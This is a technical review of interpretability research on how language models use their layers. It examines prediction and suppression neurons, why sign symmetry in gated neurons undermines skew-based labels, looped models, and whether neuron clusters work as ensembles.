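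### Other studies of depth

Research that does not count neurons also finds a change near the midpoint. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten grade-school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the norm of the residual stream dropped sharply, and it rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it hardly affected what the model computed at later tokens. The logit-lens divergence also started to fall around the midpoint. The second half of the model seems mainly to refine the next-token prediction, so one would expect to find prediction neurons there.

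Csordás and colleagues also give a reason to measure depth as a percentage. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. A peak at 85% of depth in both 12-layer and 48-layer models is consistent with this.

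In another of their results, the order looks reversed, with suppression before promotion. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer erases information from the stream, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens information already there. After a few early layers, the remaining layers in the first half of the model mostly erased information, and those in the second half mostly strengthened it.

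The two findings are compatible because a layer can suppress some features while strengthening most others. If it strengthens 49 features in the stream and weakens one, its cosine with the stream is still positive. A few hundred suppression neurons could make particular groups of words less likely in a layer that mostly reinforces the existing prediction. But the positive cosine counts against a broad reading of the fourth stage, in which the last layers clear out much of what earlier layers have written.

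*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into three phases instead of four, based on the very long vector at the first token that accompanies attention sinks. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information broadly between tokens. The long vector and the sinks then appear, and mixing largely stops. At about 85% of depth, vector lengths become more equal and attention focuses on specific positions. In Llama 3 8B, preventing the long vector from forming removed the middle phase, so that phase has causal support that the four-stage scheme lacks.

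The measurements behind this scheme show a change around the midpoint, although the scheme has no boundary there. When answers to multiple-choice questions are read from intermediate layers with the logit lens, accuracy stays nearly flat until 40% to 60% of depth and then rises sharply in sufficiently large models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not count this as a separate phase because the long vector neither appears nor disappears at that point. The two schemes therefore agree more on when predictions improve than on how to divide the network.

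The last boundary is more of a problem for the supposed link between prediction neurons and improvement in prediction. In several of these models, prediction of ordinary text improved most sharply after 85% of depth, which is about where Lad and colleagues find that prediction neurons peak and start to decline. If the timing is the same in these models, much of the improvement comes as suppression neurons take over.

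In more recent models, many predictions also settle only in late layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured when the lens prediction for each token settles in six models. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, half of the tokens settled only after 87% of the layers. The lens prediction's divergence from the final prediction fell gradually with depth, which fits fuzzy boundaries better than an abrupt transition at the midpoint.

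The phases can change with the architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer but no clear middle phase in models that add a gate to attention. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that some newer architectures have stages unlike those of older models. These differences concern attention and the stream as a whole, so the proportions of prediction and suppression neurons could stay the same even where the phases change.

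## Does the pattern hold for gated neurons, looped models and learned features?

The evidence for a shift from prediction to suppression comes mainly from GPT-2, Pythia and the first three Phi models, whose neurons each have one set of input weights. Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and most other recent open-weight models have gated neurons, which apply two sets of input weights to the residual stream and multiply the results. The skew of a gated neuron's vocabulary effect does not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a group of words. Counts based on skew can therefore show where neurons with specialised outputs are in these models, but not whether promotion or suppression is more common.

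### Two readings of the stream

A gated neuron has gate weights g, a second set of input weights u and output weights w_out. For a normalised stream vector x, it adds

silu(g · x) (u · x) w_out

to the stream, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The SiLU, also known as Swish, has nearly the same shape as the GeLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and never below about −0.28. Researchers call this design SwiGLU. Gemma has a variant, GeGLU, with the GeLU in place of the SiLU.

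The factor u · x has no lower limit, so when the gate is open (g · x is well above zero), the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u · x. A GPT-2 neuron's output weights nearly always act in one direction, but a gated neuron could raise the logits of year tokens in one text and lower them just as much in another.

The neuron's positive and negative activations correspond to different inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that g and u are roughly perpendicular in the models it surveyed. With the gate open, the activation is approximately (g · x)(u · x). If g and u have the same length, the activation is highest when x points along g + u and most negative when x points along g − u. The neuron then resembles two ordinary neurons, one that detects g + u and writes w_out, and another that detects g − u and writes −w_out.

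### Reversing two signs

Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of u and w_out together leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel:

silu(g · x) (−u · x) (−w_out) = silu(g · x) (u · x) w_out

Suppose a year neuron has an open gate with g · x = 3, so that silu(g · x) is about 2.86 (the numbers are invented):

| | Original neuron | With u and w_out reversed |
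|---|---|---|
| u · x | 2 | −2 |
| Activation | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| Vocabulary effect on year tokens | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Activation × vocabulary effect | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Skew of the vocabulary effect | Positive | Negative |

Both versions raise the years by the same amount on every text, and both have the same kurtosis. But the classifier based on skew and kurtosis would label the original a prediction neuron and the reversed version a suppression neuron.

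GPT-2 neurons don't have this symmetry. Flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights would turn a pre-activation of 3 into −3, so the neuron's activation would drop from almost 3 to almost 0.

### Why the labels should split evenly

Because of this symmetry, if a gated model starts with weights that are symmetric around zero and is trained with an ordinary optimiser, positive and negative skew should be equally common in expectation at every depth. This is a new derivation, not a published result.

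If two copies of a model differ only in the signs of both u and w_out for one neuron, they give the same outputs and so have the same loss on every batch of text. The gradients for these weights also differ only in sign. After one step of gradient descent, the copies therefore still differ only in the signs of these weights, and this remains true throughout training.

This also holds for the more elaborate optimisers that developers use. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Flipping the sign of the weights flips the sign of the first average but not the second, so the update also flips sign. Weight decay shrinks both copies by the same proportion. Muon orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, and flipping the sign of one row or column of a matrix flips the same row or column of the result.

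If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, such as a normal distribution with mean zero, the two starting points are equally likely. The trained neuron is then as likely to have output weights w_out as −w_out, so its skew is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The same argument applies to each neuron separately, so the signs behave like independent coin tosses. If 400 neurons in a layer pass the kurtosis cut-off, about 200 should have positive skew, with a standard deviation of 10. A split of 250 to 150 would be five standard deviations from even, and would suggest that the starting weights were not symmetric or that the researchers had corrected the labels for the sign of the activation.

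An even split doesn't mean the model promotes and suppresses words equally. Half of the neurons would still have positive skew even if all 400 suppressed words in practice.

### Taking the sign from real text

The remedy is to run the model on ordinary text, record the sign of each neuron's large activations, and multiply the skew by that sign. Reversing u and w_out flips the signs of both the activation and the skew, so the product stays the same. A neuron with many large activations of both signs should count as both promoting and suppressing.

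Gerstner and Schütze used a substitute that takes less compute in OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They multiplied the skew by the cosine similarity between g and u. When the gate is open, u · x is likely to be positive if g and u point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions. The reversal doesn't change this product either, but Gerstner and Schütze describe the guess as not very trustworthy.

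For six neurons in the last few layers, they also recorded the strongest activations on 20 million tokens from OLMo's training text, which allows a small check of the rule:

| Neuron | Effect of the output weights | Cosine of g and u | Label from the rule | Strongest activations | Effect at the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Raise "review" | 0.53 | Prediction | 13.8 and −2.3 | Promotes |
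| 28.9766 | Raise "well" | 0.48 | Prediction | 18.6 and −3.7 | Promotes |
| 29.10900 | Raise "these" | 0.50 | Prediction | 12.8 and −2.2 | Promotes |
| 30.10972 | Lower "when" | −0.45 | Prediction | 2.7 and −6.1 | Promotes |
| 31.9634 | Lower "again" | −0.72 | Prediction | 5.1 and −3.5 | Suppresses |
| 29.4180 | Raise "there" | −0.03 | Suppression | 14.4 and −2.3 | Promotes |

The rule agrees with the text for four of the six neurons. The correction matters for the "when" neuron, for example, because its output weights alone would classify it as a suppression neuron. It is most active where a time expression is due, and its activation there is negative, so it promotes "when".

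Gerstner and Schütze chose the "there" neuron as the clearest suppression neuron of its type, yet it activates most strongly on "here or", where it promotes "there". The cosine is almost zero for this neuron, as it is for most neurons in the models they studied, so it provides little evidence for the rule's classification.

The "again" neuron doesn't fit a single label. Its strong positive activations often occur on punctuation before words such as "Meanwhile", where they make "again" less likely. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly below zero, so the SiLU output is also slightly negative, and the resulting negative activation makes "again" more likely. A researcher who treated the SiLU as a ReLU would miss this effect.

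In most of these examples, activations of one sign are much stronger than those of the other. One likely reason is what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If g and u both resemble the vector for "review", a stream that already points partly towards "review" will usually make both readings positive. But Gerstner and Schütze picked these neurons partly because they were easy to interpret, and the strongest activation in 20 million tokens may not be typical of the rest.

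### Counts for Llama, Qwen and OLMo

In a later version of their paper, Lad and colleagues extended their study from 11 models to 16. They added the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 and the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen 2.5, all of which have gated neurons. They report the same shift from prediction to suppression across all 16 models.

The paper's appendix has curves for Pythia and Qwen. No caption identifies a similar curve for Llama, though the opening figure shows three unnamed model families. The neuron labels depend on kurtosis and the sign of the skew. The paper describes preparing the weights the same way for every model and mentions no correction for the sign of a gated neuron's activation.

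Without such a correction, the curves for prediction and suppression neurons in Qwen should nearly coincide at every depth, and small gaps and crossings would be due to chance. The claim that suppression overtakes prediction is therefore well supported in the 11 models without gates, but not in the five with gates.

The combined number of prediction and suppression neurons is still informative, because it depends only on kurtosis. If this number rises after the midpoint of a gated model, more of its neurons have begun to act on small sets of words. Lad and colleagues also measured the length of each feed-forward layer's output, which does not depend on the labels either. In all 16 models, it grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. The late feed-forward layers therefore write a lot to the residual stream, but this measurement does not show whether they mainly promote or suppress words.

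The figures for OLMo-7B do include a correction, the cosine rule. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, Gerstner and Schütze labelled 1,319 as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons. Without the correction, there should have been about 865 of each. Random errors in the rule would make the split more even, so they can't explain why prediction neurons outnumber suppression neurons three to one, but systematic errors could.

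This majority is the opposite of what the last layers of GPT-2 would suggest. However, it covers the whole model, so suppression neurons could still be more common in the final layer. The researchers also set a much stricter kurtosis cut-off, about 234 instead of the 10 used for GPT-2, so that no neuron would count as both a partition neuron and a prediction or suppression neuron.

Such a high cut-off excludes neurons that act evenly on a large class of words. If a neuron raises a share p of the vocabulary by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3. The years in the earlier example make up 0.7% of the vocabulary, which gives a kurtosis of about 141, so even a neuron that raised every year equally and nothing else would fail. Only classes smaller than about 0.4% of the vocabulary could pass. The OLMo counts therefore mostly cover neurons that affect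 a few closely related tokens, such as the forms of "review".

### Enrichment and depletion by depth

Gerstner and Schütze's main classification avoids the sign problem because it compares a neuron's output weights with its input weights. They applied it to 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Two weight vectors count as pointing in the same direction if their cosine is above 0.5, in opposite directions if it is below −0.5, and as unrelated otherwise. For the gate, only the absolute value of the cosine matters. Reversing both u and w_out therefore doesn't change a neuron's class.

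| Class | w_out compared with u | w_out compared with g | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Related | Rare (260 neurons in OLMo-7B) |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Unrelated | Early-middle layers |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Last few layers |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Middle to late layers, in some models |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Early-middle layers and last few layers |
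| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Most neurons overall |

In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction related to one they read. In layers 7 to 11 of 28, about half do. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. When the gate is open, such a neuron strengthens the residual stream's component along the u direction, whether that component is positive or negative.

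In all 12 models, the median cosine between u and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative at the end, but the details vary. In Yi-6B, 68% of the first layer's neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Their share then falls to almost zero before rising to about 25% in layers 11 to 17 of 32. OLMo-1B has many conditional depletion neurons, which reach 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

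Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons may correspond to the last of Lad and colleagues' four stages, in which the model removes features it no longer needs. Depletion differs from suppression, though, because a depletion neuron writes against a direction it reads, which can promote a word. For example, the neuron for "these" is a conditional depletion neuron that promotes "these" when the residual stream points away from it.

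In the four depletion rows of the OLMo counts, the cosine rule labels 274 neurons as prediction and only one as suppression. Nearly all the suppression neurons instead have orthogonal output or proportional change. More depletion in the last layers of Llama or Qwen therefore does not show that those layers suppress more words.

In GPT-2 and OPT, which have no gates, neurons that write in roughly the opposite direction to the one they read are instead common in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze therefore doubt that findings from older models apply to gated ones.

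Even among gated models, the weights suggest nearly the reverse of what Csordás and colleagues measured on text. In their measurements, layers mostly erased information in the first half of the model and strengthened it in the second. The difference may arise because, in a count of weights, a rarely active neuron counts as much as one that is active on every token. Csordás and colleagues also measured whole layers, including attention.

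### Models that repeat their layers

A looped model passes the stream through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Some also have layers before the repeated block, called the prelude, and after it, called the coda. Blayney and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in ordinary and looped models, and found that looped models tend to resemble ordinary ones.

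Their looped models differ in structure and in whether they have gates:

| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Loops in training | Gated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 4, 8, 4 | 32 | Yes |
| Parcae 140M | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | No |
| Parcae 370M | 4, 4, 4 | 8 | No |
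| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | No |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper that introduced Ouro, specifies SwiGLU layers (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025)).

Huginn is very probably gated too, since *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) follows its design in one set of experiments and uses SwiGLU there. The Parcae models in the table come from another set, whose neurons have a squared ReLU and no gate. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes how to build looped models from the layers of existing ones, so the retrofitted models should have the same gates as the Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama models they were built from.

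Blayney and colleagues describe no correction for the sign of a neuron's activation, so the balance between prediction and suppression labels is meaningful only for Parcae. Parcae's squared ReLU is never negative, which makes the label even more reliable there than in GPT-2. For the gated models, the results can show only where the neurons with high kurtosis are.

In the other looped models, both kinds of neuron tend to be in the coda, but Ouro has them in its repeated block because it has no layers outside it. Ouro's provisional predictions are more informative than the location of these neurons. When Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the later loops fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end. They infer that the early layers convert the stream out of a form suited to predicting words, and that the later layers then have to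 restore that form.

Ouro applies the same neurons to each token four times. Their weights stay fixed while the residual stream changes between loops, so a gated neuron could promote a word in one loop and suppress it in the next. Detecting this would require recording activations separately for each loop.

The retrofitted models are weak evidence that having a coda causes these neurons to form there, because their codas consist of late layers from an ordinary model, which probably contained many such neurons already. Parcae is a better test because it was trained from scratch. With eight loops, the 770M model runs 6 + 48 + 6 = 60 layers, and the coda is the last tenth of them. If its prediction neurons are mostly in the coda, they start to act much later than the midpoint of the computation. But the coda is also the last third of the model's distinct layers, which includes the 85% point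 where prediction neurons peak in ordinary models. Finding them mostly in the coda would therefore suggest that their location depends more on closeness to the unembedding than on how much computation has already happened.

### Features with only one sign

The features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders also avoid the sign problem. Their activations are normally zero or positive, so a feature's output vector always acts in the same direction, and the vector's skew shows whether the feature directly promotes or suppresses a set of words. A gated neuron that promotes years in some texts and suppresses them in others could appear as two features with opposite output vectors.

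This fits *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which had found about two reproducible features per neuron in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Classifying such features by skew and kurtosis in every layer would test whether suppression features outnumber prediction features in the last layers of a gated model. Weighting each feature by how often it is active would keep a rarely used sign from counting as much as a common one.

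## Do neurons that affect the same words work together?

GPT-2 medium has clusters of neurons that affect the same words, and for some classes of words it has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years is active far more often when the next token is a year, even though lowering them then makes the correct token less likely.

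Their explanation is that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has 100,000 positions. A year is plausible at 1,000 of them, such as after "She was born in", and comes next at 400 of those. At the other 99,000 positions, a year comes next only 100 times. A neuron that is active at exactly the 1,000 plausible positions is active before 80% of all years and 0.6% of other tokens, but 600 of its 1,000 activations come before something other than a year. If the rest of the model gives years a probability well above 40% at those positions, lowering it somewhat improves the predictions on average. The next section discusses this as a purpose of late suppression.

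The neuron might instead respond to the strength of the model's provisional prediction, which the residual stream usually contains by the last few layers. Such a neuron would also be most active before actual years. Gurnee and colleagues broke down the activations by the true next token, which can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, one could plot each activation against the probability that the logit lens, applied just before the neuron's layer, gives to years. If the neuron responds to uncertainty, its activation should peak at intermediate probabilities and fall as a year becomes nearly certain.

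### Averaging several readings

Gurnee and colleagues take the clusters and the firing pattern as evidence for an "ensemble hypothesis", in which each neuron in a cluster gives a noisy estimate of whether the next token is a year. If the neurons' errors are partly independent, their combined estimate is more accurate and better calibrated than that of any one neuron. When a calibrated model gives years a probability of 40%, the next token is a year about 40% of the time.

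The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If n readings each have an error of typical size σ (its standard deviation), and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Five readings with an error of 1 logit each have an average with an error of 0.45 if the errors are independent, but 0.77 if they correlate at 0.5. More neurons help little once the errors are correlated:

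| Correlation of errors | 5 neurons | 20 neurons | Limit for many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five neurons are worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

The formula applies to neurons that push in the same direction. A suppression neuron enters the sum with a minus sign, so highly correlated errors can help. Suppose a promoting neuron's activation rises by 3 for each unit of evidence that a year comes next, a suppressing neuron's activation rises by 1, and both have an error of 1. The promoting neuron alone measures the evidence with an error of 0.33 units. Subtracting the suppressing neuron's activation leaves a signal of 2 per unit. If the errors are independent, this increases the error to 0.71 units. If they correlate at 0.9, they mostly cancel, and the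 error falls to 0.22 units. So promoting neurons should have errors that correlate weakly with each other, but a promoting and a suppressing neuron can work well together when their errors are nearly the same.

Gurnee and colleagues did not measure any of these correlations. The closest measurements are in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), which studied last-layer neurons that strongly affect the prediction of rare tokens in two GPT-2 and three Pythia models. The researchers counted how many independent patterns of activity (principal components) account for 95% of the variance in a group's activations, and divided by the number of neurons. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for the rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones, so the rare-token neurons are somewhat more coordinated. In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the same researchers distinguish neurons that boost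 rare tokens from those that suppress them, and describe both kinds as parts of one subnetwork whose neurons tend to be active together.

Coordinated activity can be consistent with the ensemble hypothesis. Neurons that all estimate the probability that the next token is a year should be active at the same positions, even if their errors are independent. Measuring those errors would require subtracting the part of each activation that reflects the true probability. That probability is unknown, but a much larger model's prediction could approximate it.

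In some networks, different neurons make independent errors. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) kept random subsets of neurons in the final hidden layer of wide networks and set the rest to zero, without retraining. For large enough subsets, test error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, as it would if each neuron were another independent measurement. The experiment used random neurons, though, not neurons that act on one class of words.

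### The "-ing" probes

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on words that end in "-ing". They gave the model 24-token texts, about half of which had a last token ending in "-ing", and recorded activations at the token before it, where the model predicts the last one. They selected 32 prediction and suppression neurons with high variance. Their published examples come from GPT-2 XL. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and classify the last token as ending in "-ing" if the total exceeds a threshold. Some probes used a single neuron, and others combined the neurons that scored best individually.

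The best single probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and beat the model's average accuracy, although according to a caption in the paper, they beat that average only occasionally.

The comparison with the model is less impressive than it sounds. The paper describes the model's score as its top-1 accuracy, which depends only on the highest-ranked token. Suppose the model gives 5% to each of eleven "-ing" words and 20% to " the" (again, invented numbers). The "-ing" words total 55%, but the model's answer counts as a "no" because " the" ranks highest. The probes also benefit from training on a set where half the answers are "yes". If only 2% of tokens in ordinary text end in "-ing", a total of 10% for such tokens is five times the usual rate, and adjusting for the balanced set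 would raise it to about 84%. Adding up the probabilities of all "-ing" tokens and making this adjustment would give the model a fairer score.

A group of neurons can also outperform each of its members without averaging out any errors, if the neurons respond to different cases. One neuron might be active after "was", as in "was running", and another after "without", as in "without looking". A probe with access to both would cover more cases than either neuron alone. The ensemble hypothesis, however, requires several neurons to respond to the same cases and make different mistakes.

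The more basic limitation is that a probe shows what information activations contain, but not how the model uses it. For example, if a suppression neuron is usually active before "-ing" words, as the firing pattern in GPT-2 medium suggests, a probe will give it a positive weight as evidence for "-ing". But the neuron's output weights make "-ing" tokens less likely, so the probe's success depends on using the neuron in the opposite direction from the model.

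Lad and colleagues make a similar distinction elsewhere in the paper. They trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions. They conclude that these layers contain the information, but the model does not yet use it for prediction.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes an even clearer case, a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small whose strong activations reliably mark the tokens on which a particular group of neurons becomes active. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, whose removal does not change the election. However, four other neurons are active on almost exactly the same tokens and promote the same function words, so they may compensate when it is removed.

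### Other reasons for a cluster

Gurnee and colleagues suggest other explanations for near-duplicate neurons, and these could also apply to a cluster of year neurons. The neurons may differ on rare inputs, some may be left over from earlier in training, or weight decay may have spread one function over several neurons.

These explanations predict different results if one removes half of a cluster's neurons and then doubles the output of the rest:

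| Explanation | After removing half | After doubling the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Weaker and noisier effect on years | Normal strength, but still noisier |
| One job spread over several neurons | Weaker effect on years | Full recovery |
| Different rare inputs | Errors on the inputs that the removed neurons covered | Those errors remain |
| Leftovers | Little change, if the removed neurons are the leftovers | Depends on which neurons remain |

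The size of a cluster is poor evidence for any of these explanations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studied networks that can solve a task with either a few neurons or many, and found that the solution they reached depended on the learning rule. One variant left a circuit of 14 to 22 neurons, at most a seventh as many as another. A language model might therefore have twenty neurons that affect years because of its optimiser rather than because twenty give a better estimate than three.

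The order of removal also matters. When the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest output weights first, the concentrated network stayed above 0.9 accuracy until they had removed 62% of its neurons, while the network that spread the work out fell below that level after 20%. Removing the weakest year neurons first could make most of a cluster look unnecessary even if a few strong neurons do essential work.

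### Removing the neurons for one class

The decisive experiment would remove the promoting and suppressing neurons for one class, such as years, first separately and then together. After each removal, researchers would add up the probabilities of all year tokens at every position and compare the total with how often a year actually follows. This would measure the accuracy and calibration of the model's predictions about whether a year comes next, which these neurons supposedly determine. Removing matched random sets of neurons would serve as a control.

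The result could be misleading for two reasons. First, removing promoting neurons lowers the years' logits on average, which harms calibration even if the remaining neurons contain the same information. To correct for this, one would need to refit the average level and scale of the years' logits on separate text and count only the remaining loss in accuracy or calibration. Second, suppressing neurons may become less active when the years' logits start out lower, which would hide part of the damage. Running the test once with the suppressing neurons free to respond and once with their activations fixed at the original values would reveal this.

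No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done all of this. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B. They found the neurons with the most influence on each of ten million predictions, grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and then removed whole groups. Because they measured effects directly, the ambiguous sign of a gated neuron's output weights is not a problem.

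One of their groups has six neurons, in six layers from 2 to 14, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Over 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the group changed the prediction drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues then took 100 texts on which the group was known to matter, removed nearly all other neurons in the six layers, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. Some of the results were:

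| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The researchers call this redundant voting. The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but the other five can almost completely replace it.

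This is good evidence that neurons promoting the same words can back each other up, but weaker evidence that they average out errors. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 alone do better than four neurons that exclude those in layers 5 and 14, whereas the number of neurons kept would matter most if all six were equally good readings with independent errors. The rule for "an" also leaves little uncertainty to average out, while a year may or may not follow "born in". The KL divergence measures how well a subset preserves the model's original prediction, which may itself be wrong or poorly calibrated.

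Neurons in a group are not always redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues also found groups that suppress a word. Two neurons in layer 29 lower the probability of "fraction" and related tokens. In a text ending "we could conceivably give", the model gave " fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rose to 0.74 when the two neurons were removed. The pair therefore reduced the odds of that word by a factor of about 11. The researchers used a language model to label 5,281 groups, and it put 19.5% in a class that consists mostly of groups like this one. A group counted as suppressing a word if removing it made the model predict the same ordinary word in unrelated contexts, often where the word was plainly wrong.

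Suppression neurons can thus have a large effect on some ordinary text. The researchers counted only texts on which removing a group changed the prediction substantially, so the typical effect is smaller. They did not compare removing the neurons that promote a word with removing those that suppress it. They also left out the last two of the model's 32 layers because the influence on a single prediction seemed to be spread over more neurons there, although those are the layers where one would most want to test for an ensemble.

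Balogh did remove groups from a last layer, that of GPT-2 small, and measured perplexity on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text:

| Group removed | Neurons | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that promote common function words | 5 | +0.2% |
| Neurons that mainly suppress wrong candidates | 10 | +1.3% |
| Neurons that detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | −0.3% |
| All of these | 20 | +2.1% |

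The changes from removing each of the three groups separately add up to 1.2%, but removing them all together produces a 2.1% change. This is consistent with the groups partly compensating for each other. The suppressing neurons matter more than the promoting ones, even per neuron. But the two groups act on different words, so we can learn little from comparing them about how promotion and suppression combine for a single class.

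The averages also combine opposite effects. Removing the five promoting neurons raised perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where the layer's usual pattern of activity broke down, and lowered it by 0.4% where that pattern was intact. An experiment on year neurons would similarly need to report separate results for positions where a year is plausible and for the rest of the text, where most year neurons are inactive.

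*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) comes closer to that design for programming code. It identified sets of neurons associated with constructs such as a "for" loop, and measured the loss only where the construct's grammar determines the next token. At the end of training, removing a construct's neurons raised the loss there by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size, and the effect was larger than the random average for 14 of 16 constructs. For "try" blocks the difference was 5.95 nats, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by almost 400. The median difference was only 0.06 nats after about 4 billion tokens of training, so the sets became more important as training went on and don't look like they were left over from early training. Splitting each set into neurons that promote the correct token and neurons that suppress it would make this a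 test of whether the two kinds work together.

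## Why would a model suppress words in its last layers?

Researchers have proposed that late suppression may sharpen the prediction by removing weak candidates, correct overconfidence, clear out features the model no longer needs, or compensate for changes in earlier layers. Lad and colleagues suggest versions of the first three explanations for the suppression neurons in the final layers and don't choose between them. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so a single neuron could easily have several of these effects.

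### Sharper or flatter

Lowering the same words by the same amount can make a prediction either more or less certain. Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of all year tokens by 1. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains:

H = − the sum over outcomes of p log₂ p

The entropy over whether the next token is a year is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it gives a year a 50% probability.

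| Probability of a year before | Probability after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The neuron adds uncertainty if the probability starts above 0.62 and removes it if the probability starts lower. Its output weights are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether it sharpens or flattens predictions.

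Entropy over the whole vocabulary can change differently, because it also depends on how the probability is spread within the class. If a neuron lowers a class with total probability P by a small amount δ, then (with natural logarithms)

change in entropy ≈ δ P (1 − P) (m_in − m_out)

where m_in and m_out are the average log probabilities of the tokens inside and outside the class, weighted by their probabilities. The entropy rises if the lowered tokens are individually more probable than the others. Suppose a model spreads 90% evenly over 350 years and gives the other 10% to " London". Lowering the years by 1 makes it less certain that a year comes next, as in the first row of the table. But the entropy over all tokens falls from 8.1 to 7.3 bits, because less of the probability is spread over hundreds of years.

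A model can improve its calibration by correcting its overconfidence about a class of words without any change in entropy. Suppose a year follows 40% of the time at certain positions, but the model gives years a probability of 60%. Lowering the logits for years by 0.81 brings the probability down to the correct 40%. The average loss for predicting whether a year follows drops from 0.75 to 0.67 nats, but the entropy of that prediction does not change.

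### Entropy in the last layers

Lad and colleagues measured the entropy of the logit-lens prediction after each layer. Entropy generally falls in the late layers, as expected if those layers sharpen the prediction. But the first version of the paper reports that it sometimes rises in the final layers of some Pythia models, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that these layers reduce overconfidence. A later version no longer mentions the rise.

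Suppression neurons could contribute to both results. They would raise the entropy if they mostly lowered the probability of the leading candidate, and reduce it if they mostly lowered the probabilities of the runners-up. But attention heads and other neurons in those layers also affect the entropy, so the curves alone can't show what the suppression neurons do.

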